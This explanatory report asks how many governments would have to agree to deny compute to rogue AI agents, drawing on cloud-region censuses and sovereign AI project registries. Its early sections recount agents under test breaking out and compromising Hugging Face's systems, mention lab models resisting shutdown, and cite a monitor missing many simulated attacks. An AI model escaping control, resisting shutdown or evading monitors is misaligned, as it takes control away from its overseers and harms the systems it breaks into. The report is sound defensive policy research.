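# Sovereign AI computing programs and the number of governments needed to deny compute to rogue AI

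## What a coordinated denial of compute is, and why the location of GPUs matters

A coordinated denial of compute is joint action by governments and data-center operators to stop rogue AI agents from using the chips they run on. So far it is only an idea, discussed in research on AI emergencies alongside other ways of containing an AI system that has escaped human control, such as cutting network links or, in extreme cases, shutting down parts of the power grid. It is similar to a financial sanction, which works only if nearly every bank that might serve the customer refuses at the same time.

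How hard a coordinated denial would be depends on who controls the world's AI data centers. Many are in the United States, and a few American companies run many of the rest. But governments in the Gulf, Europe and Asia are now paying for data centers of their own. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists their reasons as economic and security interests, a wish to avoid reliance on foreign technology, and cultural influence. These reasons have little to do with rogue AI, but each new host country may add another government that has to agree before a denial can work.

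### Chips, models and agents

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. A computer must do billions of multiplications with these weights to produce each word of an answer. An accelerator does thousands of them at once, and without accelerators a large model runs too slowly to be of much use. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an Nvidia H100 GPU counts as two.

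The weights are hard to control because anyone who has the file can easily copy it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is easier to control. Large clusters use so much power and space that outsiders can detect them. Owners can keep users away from physical chips, chips can be counted, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. These points apply best to the thousands of chips that developers link together to train a leading model. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a handful of copies would be much harder to spot than a training run.

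An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running code, opening web pages and sending messages. Rogue AI agents are running copies of a model that act outside the control of their developer or any other responsible person. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly, also requiring that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition to plan for catastrophes rather than lesser incidents.

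No recorded case meets the higher bar. The closest public case, which the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, dates from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents under test broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a private company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defenses, without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez also cautions that laboratory experiments in which models resist shutdown prove that the behavior is possible, but not that it is common.

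### The steps of a denial

Gruetzemacher divides the response to such an incident into detection, verification, containment, neutralization and recovery, which is close to the sequence computer-security teams already use. For accelerators, this means identifying the agents, finding the machines, issuing a lawful order, having the operator carry it out, and checking that the agents have not resumed elsewhere.

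Identifying the agents means noticing them and establishing that nobody is in charge of them. A single company or agency can do this, so the number of countries involved hardly matters yet. Identifying them is still difficult. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

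Next, investigators have to find the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests starting from traces such as a network address. In its optimistic scenario, the agents occupy a few data centers that are easy to locate and shut off. In its pessimistic scenario, many copies run on personal computers, and finding them all may be "effectively impossible". A denial aimed at data centers would not reach those copies, even if every government took part. Borders begin to matter at this step because the operator holds the records that tie a customer to a machine, and an investigator from another country may have no right to see them. Barnett and colleagues want authorities to start tracking the location of AI chips well before any emergency.

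The number of jurisdictions matters most for lawful orders. An order binds only those the issuing government can compel, so machines under several legal systems may need several orders, each with its own court or minister and its own standard of evidence. Governments have not yet agreed on those standards. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop. A government that sees no harm on its own territory, and whose companies would lose service if the order covered the wrong machines, could reasonably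 ask for more proof than its neighbor did.

The operator carries out the order. This is the company or public body that runs the data center or its cloud service and can cut off a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as the enforcement role of computing providers, alongside securing their systems, keeping records and verifying what customers do. The technical part is fairly ordinary. Perez points out that a model only emits text, which a conventional program has to turn into action. Revoking that program's credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection will halt it whatever the model produces. The number of operators matters more here than the number of countries, because one company can close a customer's account in every country where it does business.

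After the shutdowns, someone has to watch for the agents in every country with suitable hardware, including countries that never had a reason to issue an order. Shutting down a machine does not destroy copies of the weights stored somewhere else, and a saved copy needs only new accelerators to start again. Gruetzemacher adds that relaxing containment before the threat is gone puts everyone back where they started. Governments that consent to a denial therefore have to maintain that consent until the threat is gone. If one of them lets its data centers reconnect the customer a few days after joining, it undoes part of what the others did.

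Gruetzemacher also thinks there may be few incidents between those that one operator can fix alone and those that call for simultaneous shutdowns in many jurisdictions, because an incident too big for a single data center would probably involve agents spread over many sites.

### Three governments, one data center

Suppose a data center is in Country A, a company headquartered in Country B runs it, and a manufacturer in Country C supplies its accelerators, software updates and spare parts. Which government can order the data center to deny compute to a rogue AI?

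Country A, the host government, can send officials to the building, instruct the staff or have the power cut. Country B, the home government, can order the company's headquarters to close an account or shut down the site remotely. Country C, the supplier government, can restrict exports of chips, updates and maintenance. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) connects the first two routes to established principles of international law, under which a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, sorts national control similarly, by where a data center is located and the nationalities of the company that owns it and the chip vendor.

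The supplier's route is slower than the other two. Export controls can delay a supercomputer that has not been built yet, as American restrictions on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first. They have little effect on a machine that is already running, at least until it needs a repair. That would change if chips needed a license to operate, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against tampering.

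If every route worked perfectly, a denial would need only one of the three governments for this data center. The machine would stay out of reach only if A, B and C all refused. In practice a legal claim is not the same as control. Richardson and colleagues note that it depends on enforcement power, the cooperation of the company and existing international agreements. Country A might tell the local staff to ignore headquarters, or take over the site. The company might spend weeks in court, and the agents would keep running meanwhile. (A later section takes up the laws and the past cases.)

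### Three facilities that governments call sovereign

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI." *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) credits Huang and Nvidia with much of the term's spread, and puts sovereign AI at about 14% of the company's revenue. The term has broadened as it has spread. Here, a sovereign AI project is any government-backed project to build national capacity in AI computing, models or data. Such projects range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Three kinds of computing facility are called sovereign, and they have different consequences for a denial of compute.

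A public research supercomputer is the simplest case. A university, laboratory or state agency runs it, usually with public money. Scientists apply for time, and the center decides who gets it. Outsiders generally cannot rent it by the hour, although some centers sell time to companies. The center's staff can switch it off, and the government that pays them can tell them to. The host and home governments are the same, so if that government refuses, no other government can step in except through the supplier, which is slow. However, unknown agents are less likely to run on a machine with a short list of vetted users than on a commercial cloud.

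With a subsidized domestic cloud, the state pays part of the cost and a local company operates it. Domestic start-ups and universities typically get a reduced price. The operator may sell the rest of its capacity to anyone who can pay, so outsiders can often rent it, depending on the program's rules. The local company can cut off a customer, and the host government can order it to. Nvidia sells a related arrangement, called an "AI factory", to national telecommunications companies; Telconet in Ecuador has one. As with a research center, a single government holds both the host and the home route, but outsiders can get access more easily. Of the three kinds, this is the most likely to add a government whose consent a denial would need.

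A local region run by a foreign company looks similar from the outside. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centers that a provider offers to customers as one location, and businesses can usually rent capacity there by opening an account, though providers reserve some versions for governments or the military. Who can switch it off depends on the contract, and Meinhardt and colleagues separate the offers by who operates them:

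- In the most common version, the American provider owns and runs everything and adds technical controls over data. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys. That may make it harder for Microsoft to see what a customer is running, but it does not stop Microsoft from closing the account. Both the host government and Washington have a route. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, a promise that would make little sense if no such order could reach them.
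- Elsewhere a local partner operates the cloud with the American company's technology. In France, S3NS, which the defense group Thales controls, builds on Google Cloud, and Bleu, a venture of French companies, builds on Microsoft's. Washington's route then shrinks to something like a supplier's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls in between: staff who live in the EU run it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries.
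- Some defense and intelligence customers buy systems with no connection to the provider's global network, which their own cleared staff manage. Outsiders cannot rent these, and surviving a foreign "kill switch" is part of what the buyer pays for, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is.

The protections that make a cloud more sovereign for its buyer also remove one way to switch it off from abroad. Nobody designed them with rogue AI in mind, but if a country succeeds in shielding its data centers from the US government, anyone coordinating a denial of compute would have to persuade that country's government too.

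### Counting governments

A coalition is a set of governments whose orders together can switch off a stated share of the world's accelerators. It covers a data center if at least one member can have that data center switched off. The number of governments needed to deny compute is the size of the smallest coalition that covers, say, 90% of capacity, measured in H100-equivalents.

The number of governments needed to deny compute to a rogue AI can differ greatly from the number of countries with data centers. Imagine ten countries, each hosting a tenth of the world's accelerators. If only host governments can act, covering 90% of the accelerators takes nine governments. If companies from one country run all ten sites and obey its government's orders wherever they operate, that government can do it alone. People who fear that spreading hardware will make a denial impractical are picturing something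 like the first case, while those who think most sovereign AI projects still depend on a few American companies are picturing something closer to the second.

The real world lies somewhere between the two, and where it lies may shift as new data centers open and contracts change. It is therefore an empirical question whether the spread of AI computing capacity raises the number of governments that would have to consent to a coordinated denial, and by how much.

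## Counts of countries from cloud providers' catalogs

Listing the countries where customers can rent an accelerator is one way to find out how many host governments a denial of compute might involve. Cloud providers keep the number of chips they own secret, but their customers need to know which chips they offer and where, so they publish this in catalogs. Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins, researchers with ties to the Oxford Internet Institute, have used these catalogs for two censuses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, now runs an automated version.

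### How the first census worked

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every cloud region, matched it to a country, and noted whether it offered any of five Nvidia GPUs. These were the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020, the newer H100, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to get around American export rules on sales to China. No region offered the A800 or H800.

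The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the GPUs. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly half. The American regions had better chips. Of the nine regions with H100s, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip available there. The "Compute North" is the 17 countries with A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training new models. The "Compute South" is the 13 countries whose best chip was the V100, which is more useful for running finished models. The rest of the world is the "Compute Desert". The labels follow the usual division between rich and poor countries fairly closely, although India falls in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South.

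These classes suit the researchers' question of who can regulate AI development. For example, a government in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trains a model within its borders. The North-South distinction matters less for denying compute to rogue agents, because they only need chips that can run a finished model. The list of 30 countries is therefore more relevant here than the list of 17.

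### The second census and its successors

The second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adds three European providers: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies have about 70% of the global market. The table compares the first census with the second, whose results appear in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | First census | Second census |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the catalogs | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
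| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with accelerators | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with accelerators | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips fit for training | 17 | 24 |
| Accelerator regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Accelerator regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| Accelerator regions in the EU | 9 | 27 |

(The EU figure for the first census is the sum of the member states' entries. The paper's own subtotal is 11.)

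The American and Chinese share of regions with accelerators fell from 49% to 36%. Some of that drop occurred because the second census covers more providers and includes chips from companies other than Nvidia. But the European providers run only six of the 132 regions. Even if all six are in the EU, they account for at most a third of the EU's increase.

The number of countries rose by only three, but at least three countries left the list and at least six joined it. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but in the second census Brazil is the only country in South America with accelerators. It is unclear whether providers withdrew the V100s from those three countries or the researchers changed which chips they counted.

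Reports give different totals. Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* counted 32 countries in a 2025 article that the NZ Herald reprinted. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), also gives 32. It cites the Oxford paper but closely follows the newspaper's wording. ITPro gives 33, and the consultancy Deloitte gives 34, crediting the Oxford Internet Institute.

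The figures of 32 and 33 appear to come from the same data, because the newspaper's totals for American, Chinese and European companies also add up to 132 regions. Hong Kong may explain the difference. The first census listed it separately from mainland China because it has a partly separate legal system, and merging the two would turn 33 into 32. This is a guess, though, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* groups Hong Kong with China and still reports 33. Deloitte's 34 is harder to explain. These differences matter little for denying compute to rogue AI, since adding or removing one small host would barely change the share of accelerators that a coalition covers.

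Providers have kept expanding since the second census. S&P Global (2026) counted 15 new public cloud regions from six companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024. Amazon opened a region in New Zealand and Microsoft opened one in Austria, and neither country had a region in the 2023 census. Not every new region has accelerators, so these openings can't simply be added to the earlier total. If the New Zealand and Austrian regions both have them, they add two host governments but no home government, because both companies are under US jurisdiction.

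The OECD's version began with a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which set out the nine-provider method as a way for governments to track capacity. The OECD has since replaced the manual search with software that queries the providers' systems directly. It also now counts "availability zones" instead of regions. These are smaller units within a region, and each may contain one or more data centers. The OECD sorts zones into four tiers by their best chip and puts zones without a GPU in a fifth category. The V100 is in the second tier, which means the OECD considers it good enough to run models and adapt existing ones.

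The counts of 30 and 33 are not directly comparable. The OECD reports what share of each country's zones is in each tier, and it advises caution when comparing versions of its data. Its list of providers has also changed. It now includes Baidu but, for now, omits Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which the second census covered. The OECD plans to add Huawei and the American companies Oracle and CoreWeave.

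### Who runs the regions

The governments of a data center's host country, its owner's home country and its chip vendor's home country might each order it to cut off a customer, but a count of host countries covers only the first. The three levels of control in *AI Compute Sovereignty* give very different totals. By territory, 33 countries have some control. By owner, the researchers found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have accelerators on their own soil that their own companies operate. By chip vendor, Voronoi's summary lists only the United States and China as having accelerators from domestic suppliers.

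Ownership matters most for denying compute quickly. According to the New York Times article, American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so companies from two countries ran 95% of the regions. Of the 87 regions run by American companies, 63 were outside the United States, and 19 of the 39 run by Chinese companies were outside China. American companies ran about three quarters of the 84 regions located outside both countries.

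So capacity has spread across more territory while a few companies still run most of it. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes a similar change in undersea cables. Consortia of national telephone companies used to own the cables, nearly all of which landed at a few points in the United States and Britain. Since about 2010, individual technology companies have been laying cables to many more places, so ownership has become more concentrated while the landing points have spread out.

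The same article examines why some countries host American providers and others Chinese ones. Countries that import more from the United States or China also tend to host more of that power's cloud regions. Countries with a history of conflict with either power are much less likely to host that power's providers, and the usual effect of conflict on trade doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers think this reflects choices by the host governments more than pressure from Washington or Beijing. This complicates a coordinated denial of compute, because American companies are least likely to be present in the countries that the US government would have the most trouble persuading.

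Chinese providers are less independent of the United States when it comes to chips. Sixteen of their 19 regions abroad used Nvidia hardware, which they could buy before American restrictions took effect. Voronoi reports that American chipmakers make over 95% of the world's AI accelerators. Since the researchers did not count chips, that figure is probably the share of regions where American chips are available.

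### What the catalogs leave out

The method's biggest weakness is that it records whether a region has a chip but not how many, so a region with fifty GPUs counts the same as one with fifty thousand. The first census included interviews with ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers. None would or could give numbers, but they agreed that American regions probably have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. One reason is that developers can usually send training work to the United States without losing much performance, so providers have little reason to build large clusters everywhere. Voice assistants and similar services respond faster from nearby data centers, so providers do have a reason to put weaker chips in many countries.

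A simple count of countries therefore exaggerates how far capacity has spread, and probably also how many host governments a coalition would need to cover 90% of the world's accelerators. The researchers expect that including chip numbers would make capacity look even more concentrated. The long list is still useful for finding every copy of a rogue agent, because even a small region could host one.

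The choice of providers has the opposite effect. It hides some countries altogether and makes the operators look less varied than they are. The size of the missing market share is uncertain. If the nine providers hold about 70% of the market, nearly a third is missing. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues' article on interdependence attributes roughly 70% to the three American companies alone and much of the rest to the three Chinese ones, in which case far less is missing. Both figures describe cloud services in general. CoreWeave and similar companies specialize in renting out GPUs, so they probably have a larger share of accelerators than of the whole cloud market.

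Where one of the nine providers already offers accelerators, leaving out a smaller rival does not change the number of countries, but it does omit an operator that someone would have to contact, and perhaps another home government. Where none of the nine offers them, the count misses the country itself. Telconet's Nvidia-based facility in Ecuador would not put Ecuador on the list, because Telconet is not one of the nine. The second census found accelerators in only one African country, South Africa, but the African company Cassava plans five data centers across the continent.

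The same problem affects the finding that few countries have domestically owned capacity. A country can qualify only if one of its companies is among the nine providers, so India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates could not have qualified no matter how many GPUs their companies ran. The researchers acknowledge that their result partly reflects this choice of providers, and that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully at home. The 95% share for American and Chinese companies has the same bias and is probably too high for the market as a whole.

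Private clusters, which companies build mainly for their own use, are also missing from the catalogs. Some are very large. In early 2024, Meta announced an investment in 340,000 Nvidia GPUs, none of which would appear in a cloud catalog. Leaving out private clusters understates capacity in countries already on the list and can omit a country whose only large cluster is private. One expert in the first census suspected that GPUs entering China despite export controls also end up in private clusters, since a public cloud that openly offered them would risk its business with Nvidia. Rogue agents could not open an account on a private cluster, but they might break into one, and some owners later rent out their older machines.

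Russia and Iran are also missing from the first census because none of the six providers offered GPUs there, but they may still have accelerators. Both are under Western sanctions, which would make it harder for Washington to win their cooperation in an emergency. Leaving them out may understate the number of governments needed.

For sovereign AI, the most important omission is state facilities. Finland had one cloud region in the first census, with none of the five GPUs, which puts it in the Compute Desert. Yet Kajaani, Finland, hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from the American company AMD. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method covers only public clouds partly because operators of government facilities and private clusters often publish too little data. But sovereign programs mostly build state supercomputers and clouds run by local companies,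 so the censuses are least reliable for the projects that might add independent governments. For these projects, 33 is probably an undercount of host countries.

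## Registries of government-backed projects and their operators

Researchers have to go through budgets, contracts and news reports country by country to find the state supercomputers and local clouds that the catalogs miss. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) does this for government-backed AI projects, and Richardson and colleagues did it for data centers of every kind outside the United States. The two registries cover many countries for which the catalogs list no accelerators. But some of the listed projects have only been announced, so a country's inclusion in either registry does not mean it has chips.

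### What counts as a sovereign AI project

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), compiled by Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon, excludes the United States and China. It lists a project only if a government has committed to it in writing, for example in a law, contract or memorandum, and has contributed something of value, such as money, land or tax credits. Verbal endorsements and press releases about "strategic partnerships" are not enough. The project must also aim to build domestic AI capacity in the national interest and date from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, or later. Older facilities qualify only if they have had new investment in AI since then.

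The minimum public contribution is $2 million for computing infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS kept these amounts low to avoid excluding countries with small budgets. When a government does not publish a budget, CNAS looks at the hardware and other signs of scale.

Infrastructure projects must have their computers in the country, or in the region if several countries share them. Models and datasets are exempt, so a government can qualify by paying for a language model trained on computers abroad. The index therefore probably includes more countries than the number that host, or plan to host, sovereign accelerators.

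### More projects than new governments

CNAS found one qualifying project in January 2023. The first release of its index, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Chavez in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), listed 184 projects in 67 countries. Governments launched 51 of these in the second half of 2025, the most in any half-year, and 41 in the first half of 2026, the second most.

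Infrastructure makes up 59% of all the projects, or roughly 109 of them. Its share of new projects rose from 62% in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026. These are the projects that matter for denying compute, because projects such as datasets can't run an agent.

However, about 70% of the new projects from the first half of 2026 came from countries already in the index. Six belonged to regional governments, such as Tamil Nadu in India and Bavaria in Germany. A regional project adds another operator to contact, but the national government can probably also order that operator to act.

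Ten countries entered the index for the first time. Four are in Asia (Pakistan, Nepal, Cambodia and the Philippines), three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Paraguay, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic), two in Africa (Ghana and Egypt) and one in the Pacific (Papua New Guinea). CNAS describes all ten as lower- or middle-income economies. The 16 governments with projects in 2023 were mostly those of wealthy countries in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf.

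CNAS calls the spread of projects "broad but shallow". Forty percent of the countries have a single project, while ten countries have nearly 40% of all projects. Disclosed investment is even more concentrated. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public page of CNAS's index, reports that ten countries account for about 90% of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly reports that national AI strategies are spreading among lower-income economies, but large-scale computing remains in a small number of countries.

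If chips are distributed the way spending is, a coalition could leave out most of the 67 countries and lose little capacity. But the spending figures are a rough guide at best, because CNAS adds up announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, which its sources often don't distinguish. A large plan that never goes ahead would make a country look more important than it is.

### Projects with no foreign partner

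More than three-fifths of the projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. So about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the true figure is probably higher because some projects' chips are undisclosed.

Between the April and August releases, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. About half of the projects added since January had none. There are good reasons to doubt that this means governments are becoming more independent, although it could.

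CNAS's rules define a partner as any organization whose technology the project critically depends on, including the maker of its chips, so a computing project with no foreign partner would need domestic accelerators. But CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. Many of the 37% with no foreign partner listed have probably not chosen or not named a supplier. Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputer for health research, lists only Spanish and EU partners, and its entry describes the accelerators as "not specified".

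The researchers may also apply the definition unevenly. Their entry for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, names only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The 37% is a better measure of what projects disclose than of how many could do without foreign companies.

### Planned facilities and working ones

CNAS classifies each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational. It counts a project as operational once at least some of its services are available. Only an operational facility could run a rogue agent today, but the total of 184 includes projects of every status.

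The project list is alphabetical, and its first five infrastructure projects show how much they differ:

| Project | Country | Status | Accelerators | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1HealthAI | Spain | In development | Not specified | CESGA, a public computing center |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | Operational | More than 4,000 from Nvidia | Oracle, an American company |
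| Adastra2 | France | Operational | 112 from AMD | CINES, a public computing center |
| African Compute Initiative | South Africa | In development | Not specified | University of Cape Town |
| Helios | Poland | Operational | 464 from Nvidia | Cyfronet, a university computing center |

Five projects are too few to estimate what share of the projects in the index is running. Each counts as one in the total, although the Abu Dhabi system has more than 35 times as many accelerators as Adastra2 and the two unfinished sites have no published chip counts.

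The largest system is also the only one with an American operator, Oracle. The US government could order Oracle to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi. Public institutions run the French and Polish machines, so the US government could not give their operators such an order, but both machines are small.

### The newest entrants

Papua New Guinea is the furthest along of the first-time entrants whose progress is easy to follow. In August 2026 Datec, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company Telikom, opened Kumul Cloud Infinity, a data center in Port Moresby. It has Nvidia H200 GPUs and serves government agencies, state-owned companies and private businesses, according to Developing Telecoms' *Datec launches PNG’s first sovereign cloud and AI data centre*. Datec gave no details of the data center's capacity.

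At the opening, Datec's chairman, Moses Maladina, said customers' data could stay on infrastructure "subject to our own jurisdiction" (EMTV, *Datec Launches Kumul Cloud Infinity*). Papua New Guinea's government therefore has authority over both the site and its operator. Datec's foreign partner, the cloud company CloudSigma, may also be able to shut off a customer, depending on the contract. If CloudSigma cannot, denying rogue AI all compute would also require Papua New Guinea's cooperation, though perhaps for very few chips.

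Ghana's project is at an earlier stage. In April 2026, President John Dramani Mahama announced a $250 million computing center, according to *Gov’t to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*, a notice from ISD, the government's information service. Tech Labari's *Ghana Announced a $250 Million AI Compute Center. The Details Are Scarce* noted that the government had not explained how it would fund the center or what hardware it would buy.

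In October Ghana's communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, said that the government was still procuring equipment and that the first phase would take two years, according to The Independent Ghana's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026). The budget for 2027 proposes $300 million over two years, but B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026) notes that this money also has to pay for rural mobile networks. Ghana is nonetheless one of the 67 countries in the index.

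Yguazú Digital is a data center that Paraguay and Taiwan plan to build together in Paraguay. The two governments signed a memorandum in May 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, Paraguay sign MOU on sovereign AI computing center investment* (2026). Taiwan will provide $200 million, and Nearshore Americas' *Taiwan Backs Paraguay’s AI Data Center Push* gives an initial power capacity of 10 megawatts and an opening date of late 2027. European Values' *AI Diplomacy in Action* describes a company that the two governments would own equally, with a "Digital Data Embassy" to give its servers and data special protection.

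Depending on the terms of that protection, Paraguay might need Taiwan's agreement before it could switch off a customer, because embassy status usually limits what the host government can do at a site. Denying compute at this one site would then require the consent of two governments. China does not recognize Taiwan's government, which would make a joint request that included Beijing more awkward.

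The other Paraguayan project is private. Crusoe, an American company, plans to build a data center with a local partner, Araico, and bring its first computing capacity online in mid-2027, according to ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026). If Crusoe operates it, Washington could act through the company without Paraguay's help. The project would not qualify for CNAS's index unless the government made a material contribution, so the index could include Paraguay's joint venture with Taiwan but omit a larger American site in the same country.

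The projects that put Uruguay and the Dominican Republic in the index are less clear. Convergencia Latina reported that Uruguay's state telecommunications company, Antel, planned to spend more than $10 million on AI equipment by the end of 2026. The Dominican government has an agreement with Nvidia that includes a "National AI Factory", according to DR1. Either project could add a small host country with a local operator.

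Cloud catalogs already listed accelerators in South Africa, so the new research cluster at the University of Cape Town adds an operator but no new host government. UCT (2026) announced in March that the cluster gets money from a British and Canadian program. CNAS lists an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million for it.

### Who operates 775 data centers

Richardson and colleagues wanted to know how often a government could reach a data center abroad through the company that runs it. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about sovereign computing projects in each of 193 countries. They read the underlying sources themselves and searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. The list includes projects in China, private and public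 projects, planned and existing ones, and many data centers with no stated connection to AI.

Few projects publish their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. This assumes a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, but land and labor cost more in some countries, and an expensive data center for ordinary cloud services may have few accelerators. The figures for AI projects are more relevant to rogue agents, but they depend on whether a news report or press release happened to mention AI.

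| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic organization | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but those projects accounted for nearly half of the total value. The Chinese figures include data centers inside China. Outside China, Chinese companies operated only 6% of the projects, accounting for 1% of the value, although the researchers think these shares are understated because public data is scarce.

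American and Chinese operators rarely appeared in the same country. Among projects with a known American or Chinese operator, American companies accounted for all the value in 26 countries and Chinese companies in eight. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

The biggest uncertainty comes from the projects with no identified operator, shown in the last row of the table. They make up over half of the projects and 36% of the value. If American companies ran all of them, the American share of the value would be 84% instead of 48%. For AI projects, it would be 81% instead of 56%.

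American companies have about three quarters of the value of the projects whose operator is known, but their share of the rest may be different. It could be lower, because American operators were probably easier to identify. The researchers began with a list of well-known companies, which had ten American names, twelve Chinese ones and only four from other countries. A report on a new Microsoft data center will nearly always mention Microsoft, while a local telecommunications company or a ministry's own computing center could easily escape notice. The share could also be higher, because some of the projects were still plans, and governments may since have hired American companies to run them.

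Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. They start with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54% of capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remainder brings the total to about 76%, or 80% for AI data centers. If American companies ran all the projects with no identified operator, the 76% total would rise to roughly 93%. They warn that 76% may be too high, because China's data centers are underreported and unlikely to have American operators.

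Some of these projects may never have opened. About 12% had reported delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or similar setbacks. The rate was 36% in Russia and 30% in both Malaysia and Pakistan. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. CNAS now lists Pakistan as a first-time entrant, but its high rate of setbacks is a reason to be cautious about counting it as a new host.

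### Why the two registries seem to disagree

CNAS reports that about half of sovereign AI projects have an American partner, while Richardson and colleagues found an American operator in only 18% of the projects in their registry. When projects are measured by value instead of number, however, their registry suggests much greater dependence on the United States.

Much of the difference arises because a company can be a partner in a project without operating it. Poland's Helios has American partners, because Nvidia made its GPUs and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the system, but a Polish university center operates it. Richardson and colleagues also counted American companies in any role, including supplying hardware. On that measure, American companies took part in 41% of AI projects, not far from CNAS's half, and in 93% of AI investment.

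The registries also differ in scope. CNAS leaves out data centers that American cloud companies build abroad with their own money, while Richardson and colleagues include them. These data centers can be very expensive, so governments can start dozens of small projects while American companies still operate most of the capacity in the same countries.

Half of the 184 projects in CNAS's registry date from the year to June 2026, well after Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data. If local organizations run most of the new projects, the American share of 48% may now be too high. But American companies have also kept building abroad, and neither registry covers both trends over the same period.

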